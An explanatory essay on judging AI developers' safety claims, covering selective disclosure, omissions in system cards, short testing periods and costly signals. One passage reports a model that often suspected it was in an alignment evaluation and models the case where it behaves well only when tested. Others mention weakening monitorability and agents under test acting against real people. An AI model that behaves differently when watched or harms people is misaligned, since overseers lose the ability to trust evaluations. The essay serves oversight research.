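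The best evidence of a developer's candour therefore comes from times when it had something unwelcome to report. In the example, these are the three broken promises. If the developer announced all three failures itself, the reader could count them as three successes for candour, which would raise the estimate from the starting 53% to 64%. If outsiders had to uncover all three, the estimate would fall to 41%. The seven kept promises hardly count here, because the developer had nothing to hide.

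By this measure, Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting that it had run without bioweapons filters for eleven months, although the lapse itself counts against its safeguards. Failing to list changes to a safety framework counts against a developer, but only slightly, because the new text is public and anyone can find the changes by comparing the two versions.

Outsiders will also tend to overestimate candour, because they cannot count failures that a company hides. Some companies have made hidden failures harder to discover. Kahn reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their equity if they criticised it, or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it too had used non-disparagement terms in some severance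 agreements, and said it would not enforce them. It now promises in its policy not to impose terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns. A company's clean record is weaker evidence of candour if former employees could not speak freely during the period it covers.

A developer knows that people may notice if it breaks a public promise, but it may be the only party that ever sees an unfavourable test result. It could therefore keep its promises quite reliably and still slant its test reports. A reader who suspects this should set h below the figure that the developer's record on promises suggests.

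### How much to borrow from other companies

Giving the industry average the weight of ten observations was an arbitrary choice that affects the result. With a weight of two, the estimate for the developer in the example would be 67%, close to its own record, and with a weight of 40 it would be 56%, close to the industry average.

The right weight to give the average depends on how much companies resemble each other. The 16 companies' scores ranged from 13% to 83%, so the average is a weaker guide to an unknown company than it would be if all had scored near 53%. A range that wide among 16 companies suggests a standard deviation of around 20 percentage points, which corresponds to a weight of about five. With that weight, the estimate for the developer would be 64%.

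The average also depends on which companies are included. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were the six highest scorers, each with at least 60%. Someone judging one of them could reasonably start above the 53% average. But large developers also publish more, so their higher scores may partly reflect more thorough documentation rather than better conduct.

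How much one developer's record should affect trust in the others depends on the kind of promise. Competition puts pressure on all developers, so if one abandons an expensive precaution because its rivals will not match it, a reader should trust similar promises from the others less. Anthropic's policy now makes this dependence on rivals explicit. A decision to conceal a bad test result reflects more on the company and the people running it, so a reader has less reason to distrust its competitors.

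Companies seem to differ less in how they describe revisions than in how well they document their conduct. By Zhu's strict standard, companies' accounts left out between 57% (OpenAI) and 86% (Microsoft) of their changes, though the Microsoft figure rests on only 21 changes. For a developer that Zhu did not study, the pooled figure of 64% is a sensible first guess at the share of changes its next list will leave out. This assumes that the developer publishes a list, and xAI did not publish one.

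## What a developer leaves out, and what its silence shows

A system card can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true, and so can an accurate summary of a revised safety framework if it omits the most important changes. Selective disclosure means reporting true findings chosen because they favour the speaker. The AI safety researcher Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, found many examples in developers' announcements up to mid-2024, but thought that specific claims about test scores were "almost always correct". When OpenAI released GPT-4o, it reported a score of 88.7% on a general knowledge exam. It had let GPT-4o reason step by step, but compared the result with scores that rival models got without doing so. Tested the same way as the rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%.

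A choice of statistics can have the same effect. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon. Students did better with the model at three stages and experts at all five. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate questions, which raised the standard of proof for each, and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan argued that the stages were parts of one task and that adding them together produced a significant effect for people with some expertise. Chan also cautioned that exaggerated claims are not always deliberate, because it is hard to know how well a model performs.

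### Five tests, one published

The test in the earlier example gives a reassuring result for 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, so a single honest report of a reassuring result has a likelihood ratio of 4.75. If the developer instead runs five independent tests of this quality and publishes only one result, choosing a reassuring one if it can, the ratio falls to about 1.5. A dangerous model does badly on all five tests with a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the developer has a reassuring result to publish in the other 67% of cases. With a safe model it almost always has one, so the ratio is about 1/0.67.

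The claim has lost about three-quarters of its weight, although the published result is true. The loss depends on how many tests the developer could choose from, and the table shows this for a reader who starts at 80%.

| Tests run | Chance that a dangerous model passes at least one | Likelihood ratio | Reader's confidence after one good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.75 | 95% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.8 | 92% |
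| 5 | 67% | 1.5 | 86% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.1 | 82% |
| 20 | 99% | 1.0 | 80% |

A developer that published all five results would be far more convincing, even if one of them was bad. Four good results out of five have a likelihood ratio of 32, which would raise the reader's confidence from 80% to 99%. Three good results out of five have a ratio of 0.42, which would lower it from 80% to 63%. A developer with three good results and two bad ones therefore has a strong motive to publish only the good ones.

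Real tests of the same model are not independent, which limits what a developer can gain by choosing which results to report. If all five tests always agreed, the choice would make no difference and the ratio would stay at 4.75. But developers can also choose between model versions, prompts and numbers of attempts, so they may have many more than five results to pick from.

People make some allowance for evidence being shown selectively, but too little. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students. One student, the sender, saw whether an urn was red or yellow and drew lettered balls from it. The letter A was on 45% of the balls in red urns and 10% of those in yellow urns. The sender showed some of the balls to a second student, who guessed how likely the urn was to be red. Senders could not lie about the balls, but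 they earned more when the guess was higher.

When the sender had drawn only one ball and showed an A, the average guess was 82%, which is correct. When the sender had picked the A from 50 balls, the average guess fell only to 64%. A yellow urn yields at least one A in 50 draws 99.5% of the time, so an A from a sender who always showed the best ball would justify a guess barely above 50%. Some senders held back good balls when the urn was yellow, so guessers had reason to go a little higher, but guesses in this version of the game were still about 10 percentage points too high.

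Showing more evidence helped only if it was a large enough share of what the sender had. When senders had ten balls to choose from, letting them show three instead of one raised the correlation between the urn's colour and the best possible guess from 0.43 to 0.82. With 50 balls, the correlation rose only from 0.38 to 0.39. Similarly, the length of a 200-page system card is reassuring only if the developer did not run vastly more tests than it reported.

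A few bad results in a report don't prove that it is complete. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) shows mathematically that the best strategy for someone who chooses which data to disclose is roughly to exaggerate somewhat, then publish the mix of results one would expect if the exaggerated claim were true. A developer following this strategy would include some disappointing scores, because a report without any would look suspicious.

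### Why silence should be bad news

In theory, readers can force developers to publish by assuming the worst about anything they leave out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and the economist Sanford Grossman, independently in the same year, showed how this leads to full disclosure. In this process, called unravelling, readers' scepticism about silence pushes all but the worst parties to disclose.

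Suppose five developers have safeguards that block 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of attacks. Each developer knows its own figure and can publish it at no cost, but cannot publish a false one. Readers know all this except which developer has which figure, and they assume that a silent developer has the average figure of all the silent developers.

| Step | Silent developers | What readers assume about each | Who gains by publishing |
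|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50% | 90 and 70 |
| 2 | 50, 30, 10 | 30% | 50 |
| 3 | 30, 10 | 20% | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 10% | Nobody |

The two best developers publish first because readers would otherwise assume they were average. This lowers the average among the developers still silent, which gives the next best one a reason to publish, and so on. Eventually only the worst developer is silent, and readers correctly assume that its safeguards block 10% of attacks.

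This result depends on strong assumptions, including that readers know the developer has the evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers might withhold facts whose release would not hurt the firm's earnings, and economists have since built on the explanation that a manager may have nothing to report. Suppose that only half of developers have tested their safeguards, and that the untested safeguards vary as much as the tested ones. Readers cannot tell whether a silent developer has tested, so they assume 41%, the average for all silent developers. The developers at 30% and 10% therefore do better by staying silent, and the unravelling stops.

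It also stops if publishing harms the developer, perhaps because the details help its rivals. If that harm is as bad for a developer as losing 25 points in readers' estimation, only the developers at 90% and 70% will publish. Readers will assume 30% for the others, which is too low for the developer at 50%. A reader who treats every silence as an admission will therefore sometimes misjudge a fairly safe developer.

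Finally, the process depends on readers being suspicious of silence. If they ignored it and went on assuming 50%, the process would end at the first step. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple laboratory game in which one player had private information and chose whether to disclose it before the other acted. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, so those who withheld information had mostly judged their audience correctly.

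Farina and colleagues measured a similar mistake when their senders had only one ball to show or hide. Senders showed it 66% of the time, but the theory predicted at least 78%. Guesses after silence were about 10 points too high, compared with 5 points when the sender showed the ball. Readers of AI safety claims will probably do worse than players who learn the truth after every round, because these readers seldom find out what a developer left out.

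### What system cards leave out

Many AI products have no safety documentation of their own, so readers have clearly not forced every developer to publish it. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, researchers examined 30 leading AI agents (chat, browser and workflow bots) and found system cards written specifically for only four.

Missing test results are harder to notice when a developer reports others. A developer can test a model without safeguards to learn what an attacker who got past them could do, or with safeguards to learn whether they work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies reported only one kind of test. Anthropic reported only tests without safeguards for its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and Google reported only tests with them for Gemini 1.5. OpenAI reported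 both for its o1 model.

Tests of what a model knows and tests of whether it complies with dangerous requests can each miss what the other finds. On a set of chemistry questions related to weapons, both o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75%. When Bowen and colleagues turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Readers who see only one of the two results should ask about the other, but they may not think to. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two facts expected readers to become more suspicious if they disclosed only one, but readers did not.

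Developers also leave out reasoning. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025), Stein-Perlman argued that companies rarely explained why they considered a model safe despite its strong results on dangerous tasks. OpenAI's o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, but did not say why o3 fell short of that or what score would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the company's thresholds for bioweapons-related abilities, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests had led to that conclusion.

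AI Lab Watch also criticised companies' efforts to get a model's best performance, known as elicitation. Weak elicitation lowers scores, which makes a model look safer on tests of dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability after giving its model one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. On part of another set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable.

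Stein-Perlman admitted cherry-picking these examples, because companies published too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show how much elicitation can matter, but not how often it goes wrong. A higher score also doesn't always mean that a model is dangerous. Other researchers raised a Meta model's score on one set of hacking tests from 5% to 100%, but Stein-Perlman still thought the model lacked dangerous abilities.

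### The STREAM comparison

A more systematic check followed in October 2025, when *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied a reporting standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, is for tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers whether a developer has reported its tests clearly enough for outsiders to assess them, not whether the tests were any good.

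Of the 23 criteria, 16 had been met in full or in part by at least one developer for at least one test, and eight of those had been met in full. But no developer met the criteria consistently. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic at least partly met 11 of 23 for its best test, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19 for its best. None of the three even partly met the other seven criteria, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what results would have led to a different conclusion.

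Some omissions changed how safe a model looked. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. This comparison with experts somewhat favours Gemini, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

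OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. It had used an easy format with one correct answer per question. In a harder format, which required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The test's designers recommended the harder format only after OpenAI had published its report, so OpenAI's use of the easier one is not good evidence that it meant to hide an improvement.

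The comparison covers three reports from one spring. Scoring them required judgement, although the researchers let the companies comment before finalising the scores. The researchers picked three of the most detailed reports available. Other developers published too little about these tests to compare, so the industry as a whole was probably less open than these results suggest.

### Reports in 2026

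In a later post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now accepted that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. The companies therefore had to show that their safeguards block misuse and that nobody can steal the model, rather than explain away high scores. As a result, omissions about filters and security now matter more than omissions about virology.

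Developers have partly filled some of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found. Anthropic's September card stated which scores on its virology tasks the company treats as notable. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card that it would investigate further and be more cautious if it saw "more substantial deterioration" in the most safety-relevant categories of one set of tests. That is better than nothing, but a reader can't tell how large a deterioration would count.

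Comparing one card with the next is still difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* warns that readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in earlier cards, because the company's policies, datasets and graders change. The warning is candid, but it means readers have to rely on the comparisons OpenAI chose to include.

The clearest improvement is that some outside testers now publish their own results. SecureBio, which designed the virology test, examined GPT-5.6 Sol before its release with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes the model as highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks. Readers don't have to wonder whether OpenAI picked those benchmarks to make the model look harmless. Outside testing also helped OpenAI rank first for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's *AI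 Safety Index Summer 2026*. Anthropic ranked first overall, partly for its relative transparency.

### When silence has a good reason

Some details would help an attacker, such as the name of a pathogen in a test question or the exact prompts that get the best performance from a model, and others would help a competitor. Silence also has a likelihood ratio, which compares how often developers would withhold good results with how often they would withhold bad ones.

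Suppose that 90% of developers with a good score would publish it, but only 30% of those with a bad one. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.7, or 0.14, and lowers a reader's confidence that the score is good from 80% to 36%. Now suppose that the developer has left out a set of dangerous prompts, which 20% of developers would publish after a good result and 15% after a bad one. The ratio is 0.8/0.85, or 0.94, and the reader's confidence falls only from 80% to 79%. These figures are invented, but doctors who knew that an antidepressant trial had gone unpublished were in a situation like the first, with a ratio of 0.04.

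Other developers' reports can help show whether security explains an omission. Google DeepMind left out human experts' scores on the virology test, but OpenAI and Anthropic both included them, so security was probably not the reason. A developer's own past reports can help in the same way. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic said in its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7 that one biology test was no longer hard enough to rule out danger. It used the test again for Claude 4 and reported scores below the threshold, without mentioning its earlier warning. Anthropic may have had a reason for leaving the warning out, but it can't have been secrecy, since the warning was already public.

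A good reason for withholding information should also cover everything withheld. The danger of naming a pathogen justifies blacking out the name, but not withholding the number of questions or the score. Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI had published redacted example questions in an earlier study. Developers also worry that published questions will end up in training data and spoil the test, but publishing one example carries much less of that risk than publishing the whole set.

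When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that party's statement in the report. This lets readers tell whether a developer is protecting sensitive information or hiding a problem, provided that the third party is free to say what it found. METR's November assessment of research speed at Anthropic worked in a similar way. METR had seen the redacted evidence and told readers how much was missing, so the redactions are only weak evidence against Anthropic.

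Sometimes a developer omits results because they would be redundant. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a model built for biological research, leaves out results from outside biology. OpenAI explained that the model's other abilities were comparable to those of GPT-5.5, the model it was trained from, and that both had received the same safety training. Readers can look up the results for GPT-5.5, but they have to take OpenAI's word that the two models are comparable, because OpenAI offers the new one only to vetted organisations. A customer with access could check by rerunning a few public tests.

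## Release deadlines and short testing periods

Even a developer that publishes every test result may have had only a few days to run the tests. A release deadline leaves less time for testing, so testers miss more faults. Once a company has set a launch date, it also takes stronger evidence to stop the launch.

### What extra days are worth

Suppose that a dangerous model misbehaves at random, 0.1 times a day on average, and that testers always recognise the behaviour when it happens. The chance of catching it at least once in t days is

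1 − exp(−0.1t)

where exp is the exponential function. Seven days of testing catch the behaviour with a probability of 0.50, and thirty days with a probability of 0.95. The miss rate e is whatever remains, so it falls from 0.50 to 0.05. The table puts these miss rates into the earlier formula for an interested source, again with h = 0.7, f = 0.05 and a reader who starts at 80%.

| Days of testing | Chance of catching the behaviour | Likelihood ratio of "safe" | Reader's confidence after "safe" |
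|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 1.2 | 83% |
| 7 | 50% | 1.5 | 86% |
| 14 | 75% | 2.0 | 89% |
| 30 | 95% | 2.9 | 92% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 3.2 | 93% |

Extending the testing period from seven days to thirty matters far more than extending it from thirty to sixty. After a month, most of the remaining doubt is about whether the developer is being candid, which longer testing does nothing to settle.

Rarer faults take much longer to find. If the behaviour appears once in a hundred days on average, thirty days of testing have only a 26% chance of catching it, and ninety days have a 59% chance. A week without incident rules out, with 95% confidence, only behaviours that appear more than about 0.43 times a day.

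Days are a rough measure of how much testing a developer has done, because running ten copies of a test at once gives seventy days' worth in a week. This is fairly cheap when the tests are automated. But more copies don't help much when someone has to invent a new test, or when a fault appears only late in a long task. During internal use, OpenAI's model for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's earlier tests had missed.

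### When the launch date comes first

A company weighing only its own costs will postpone a launch if the chance that the model is dangerous, times the cost of releasing a dangerous model, is greater than the cost of waiting. Suppose a dangerous release would cost it $1 billion and a month's delay $50 million. It will wait if it thinks the chance of danger is above 5%. If it has told customers the date and a rival is launching the same week, so that the delay would cost $250 million, it will wait only if the chance is above 25%. A company whose tests leave a 10% chance of danger would therefore delay in the first case but launch in the second.

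Such pressure can reduce h even if nobody lies, because staff may sincerely explain away a worrying result. If h falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the ratio after thirty days of testing falls from 2.9 to 1.9, slightly less than two weeks of testing would have given without the pressure.

Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of a regulator. The regulator learns about a product gradually, from steady evidence of its quality and occasional harmful events, and gets a bonus for deciding by a set date. The bigger the bonus, the more often the regulator approves products it should have rejected, and the errors can grow much faster than the bonus does. The deadline in this model comes from outside, whereas an AI company usually picks its own launch date and can move it, so it has less excuse for errors caused by a deadline.

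### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The best-known evidence on deadlines and safety comes from drug reviews at the FDA. Under a 1992 law, drug companies paid fees to the agency, which had to review nine out of ten applications by a deadline or risk losing some of the money. The deadline was six months for urgent drugs and twelve months, later shortened to ten, for the rest.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that approvals clustered just before these limits. An urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the law, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth.

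They then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning (a prominent safety warning on the label) and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Both estimates are very imprecise. Going by the standard errors, the plausible range is 1.2 to 8.7 for the first and 1.5 to 32 for the second.

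A drug approved in the tenth month had been under review longer than one approved in the seventh. So if the association is real, a shortage of total review time is unlikely to fully explain it, and something probably goes wrong near the end of the review. Carpenter and colleagues suspect hurried work on labels and less consultation with outside advisers. FDA staff complained in a 2003 survey of a rush to finish labels, and drugs reviewed under the deadlines went to advisory committees less often than earlier drugs had. But the researchers did not test this explanation directly, and they accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm by getting drugs to patients sooner.

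Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the whole finding in *Time Enough for Safety*. They wrote that the data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected the data and added plausible controls, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA official, so the critics had an interest in the answer too, but that does not make the errors less real. Confounding is possible, since easy cases may finish early and difficult ones may run up to the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by comparing similar drugs, but they could match them only on characteristics they could observe.

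*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, though no law sets these dates. Drugs approved just before them had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths, and the pattern was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most. This too is a correlation, but it makes a general link between deadlines and safety problems more believable because it does not depend on the FDA's legal deadlines.

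It would be unwise to apply the studies' figures of 3.27 and 6.92 to AI. The studies only justify trusting a decision made right before a deadline somewhat less than the same decision made at another time. If deadlines affect the judgement of the FDA, which doesn't sell the drugs it approves, they probably affect a company approving its own product at least as much.

### How long testers of AI models have had

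In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into the work. A week of testing would have about a 90% chance of missing a fault that appears on average once in sixty days. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Testers had often worked on earlier versions of a model, which the company said were practically the same as the released ones.

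Both reports relied heavily on unnamed people, but developers and testers have since published many of the dates. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects them from system cards and evaluators' reports. In the table, AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

| Model and launch | Outside tester | Time the tester had |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
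| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks (METR) or 15 days (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week, on an early version |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, on two pre-release versions |

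A Claude model did much of the research for this list, and a person spot-checked it. The list omits the many models whose developers never said how long outsiders had to test them, so it may not be typical. The testing periods did not get steadily shorter, since METR had more time with GPT-5 than with o1-preview. All of them were shorter than 20 business days, which is appropriate for most systemic risks under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The closest was GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before launch.

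Outside testers had also been trying out versions of GPT-4o since early March, about ten weeks before launch. The single week covered only one set of tests, though an important one.

Testers who get access to a model shortly before its release can end up with nothing to report. Apollo Research, which examines models for deceptive behaviour, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic openly disclosed this in the system card, but a reader who noticed only that Apollo had access might assume it had found no problems. Anthropic had also acknowledged that outside testers of Sonnet 4.5 worked at "fairly short notice".

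### Tests on earlier versions

Developers answer complaints about short tests partly by pointing out that testing goes on throughout training, not just in the last week. This argument has some merit. Microsoft had more than 70 experts attack successive versions of GPT-5 over several weeks, although Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor. Time spent testing an earlier version counts in full if that version already had the dangerous behaviour.

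Testing an earlier version reveals little about dangers that arise in later training. Suppose testers had thirty days with an earlier version, but one in five dangerous models became dangerous only in the training that followed. The overall miss rate rises from 5% to 24%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 2.9 to 2.1, about what two weeks with the final version would have given. A reader therefore needs to know what changed after the test. Extra training to make a model refuse dangerous requests is less worrying than training that makes it better at hacking, though either could have side effects.

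### What more time does not fix

The calculation so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it would act against its makers' intentions.

Suppose a dangerous model considers this possibility 96% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. Testers would see the bad behaviour 0.004 times a day instead of 0.1. Thirty days of testing would have only an 11% chance of catching it, and the likelihood ratio would be 1.05. Even a full year of testing would miss it in almost a quarter of cases.

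That is the worst case. The 96% figure is about what the model considered, and a model can suspect a test and still act as it would elsewhere. In this instance its suspicion was correct. But a reader can't tell from good behaviour alone whether the model would act the same way outside a test, and another month of testing would hardly help. Tests that look more like ordinary work, or records of ordinary work itself, would help more.

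Testers also have to recognise a fault when it occurs. They increasingly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If monitors notice only half of the incidents, thirty days of testing will reveal about as many as fifteen days would if monitors noticed them all.

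Testers also cannot always use the time they have. AISI stopped its riskiest hacking evaluations after an incident in August 2026 in which AI agents under test took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced at the start of October that most of the work could resume. The agents had internet access to make the test realistic, so the institute had to weigh realism against the danger of the test.

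### Waiting before internal use

Staff may have been using a model for months before its public launch, yet most arguments about testing time concern the weeks just before the launch. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that internal use of a powerful model could carry unacceptable risks, and that even storing one could, because someone might steal it. A later post, *Beware delaying public deployment*, warned against holding back public releases without also delaying development and internal use.

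*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposed a minimum testing period for each version of a powerful model. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because faults in more capable models can take longer to surface, for instance when many copies work together. Developers could keep training the model during this period, and an auditor could allow early use in an emergency.

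On the figures used above, 10 days would give a likelihood ratio of 1.7 and 90 days would give 3.2, with most of the gain coming in the first month. The fingerprint may be as valuable as the extra time, since it lets an auditor confirm that the version in use is the one that was tested. A compulsory wait also weakens the second effect of a deadline, because the company loses very little by testing for another day while nobody is allowed to use the model.

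The FDA's experience suggests a risk that companies will treat the last day of the minimum wait as the release date. However, the FDA's deadline was a maximum, and reviewers faced a penalty for exceeding it, while companies would face none for waiting longer than the minimum.

The proposal is weaker on which models it covers. A model would qualify if it was substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. The developer would judge this first, which is another claim by an interested source, often about a model no outsider has seen. annawang would penalise developers that judged wrongly but doesn't specify the penalty. An auditor with a list of fingerprints also can't tell from the list alone whether staff are using an unlisted version.

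Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive called for laws that include limits on how fast AI improves itself (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, describe the proposal as requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The wait covers only research aimed at making future models more capable, so staff can use a new model for other work immediately.

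*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) called the offer of 14 days inadequate, and *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argued that many years of slowdown are needed to make the risks very small. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months, because research carries on with the previous model.

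These objections are about slowing AI down. For someone who only wants better-tested claims, a small delay is an advantage, because developers give up little to do the testing. Fourteen days would raise the ratio in the example from 1 to 2, but only if the company spent them testing for the right faults and reported what it found. A ban on one kind of use doesn't ensure that the company does either.

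### Facts about timing to look for

Short tests raise e, while pressure from a launch date can lower h. Readers of a system card should look for facts that bear on either:

- **Days of actual testing.** Access for a week may mean only two or three days of work. A tester who had access but reached no conclusion adds nothing to the claim.
- **The version.** If the card does not say which version outsiders tested, it is safer to assume an earlier one and raise e.
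- **When the company fixed the date.** An announcement made before the results came in is a reason to lower h a little.
- **Whether a result has ever moved a date.** Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public for at least four months in 2026, which suggests that commercial pressure does not always win there.
- **Signs that the model noticed the tests.** If it often did, a long testing period should reassure the reader less.
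- **Tests after launch.** METR published its report on GPT-4o almost three months after the release. It has also tested DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement. A customer who can wait for such a report doesn't have to rely on what testers managed before the launch.

Developers often don't say how many days testing lasted. Security concerns hardly justify that omission, so a reader who finds no figure should assume that the testing period was short.

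## Statements that cost nothing and signals that are costly to fake

A developer could fill that gap by printing "we tested this model for thirty days" in its system card. But if nobody can check, it could print the same sentence just as easily after three days of testing. Economists call such statements cheap talk. A costly signal is an act or statement that costs an unsafe developer more than a safe one, so it deserves more weight than cheap talk.

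### How much cheap talk can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a speaker can tell a listener when the speaker can say anything without penalty and the two want different things. Suppose a developer knows what percentage of attacks its safeguards block, and a reader initially considers every figure from 0 to 100 equally likely. The reader wants an accurate estimate, but the developer wants the reader's estimate to be 10 points too high.

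The reader can't believe exact figures, because the developer would then add 10 points to each. If the reader subtracted 10, the developer would add 20. But a rough statement can work. Suppose the developer says "weak" below 30 and "strong" above it, so that the reader guesses 15 after "weak" and 65 after "strong". A developer whose true figure is 30 would like the reader to guess 40, which is 25 points from either guess. Developers below 30 therefore do better by saying "weak" and those above 30 by saying "strong", so nobody gains by lying.

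Fewer such statements are possible as the gap between what the two want widens. The table shows the best case for each gap, with the reader's remaining error given as a standard deviation.

| How far too high the developer wants the estimate | Distinct statements the reader can believe | Reader's remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 | 6 points |
| 5 points | 3 | 13 points |
| 10 points | 2 | 18 points |
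| 25 points or more | 1 | 29 points |

The developer in the last row, with an h of zero, says the same thing whatever it knows, so the reader learns nothing. Even when the gap is small, the reader may ignore everything the developer says, and then the developer has no reason to choose its words carefully.

AI developers' interests partly overlap with their readers', because a dangerous release can hurt the developer too. Coarse ratings such as "low" and "very low" are roughly what the theory predicts from such a source. The ratings may also be coarse because nobody can measure the risk more precisely.

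### What makes an act hard to fake

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers could tell productive workers from unproductive ones before hiring them. In Spence's example, a productive worker is worth a wage of 2 and an unproductive one a wage of 1. Education doesn't make either more productive, but each unit takes effort equivalent to 0.5 in wages for the productive worker and 1 for the unproductive one. If employers pay the higher wage only to people with 1.5 units of education, getting it is worthwhile for a productive worker, who gains 1 in wages for effort worth 0.75, but not for an unproductive worker, whose effort would be worth 1.5. If education took the same effort for both, either both would get it or neither would, and employers would learn nothing from a degree.

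The same reasoning gives a test for any safety gesture, which is whether it would cost more for a developer with something to hide. Suppose a developer gains $100 million if it is believed, and letting outside investigators read its files costs $10 million in staff time. If the developer is hiding a serious failure, there is also a 60% chance that the investigators find it, which would cost another $300 million. Its expected cost is then $190 million, more than the $100 million it would gain, so only a developer with nothing to hide will open its files.

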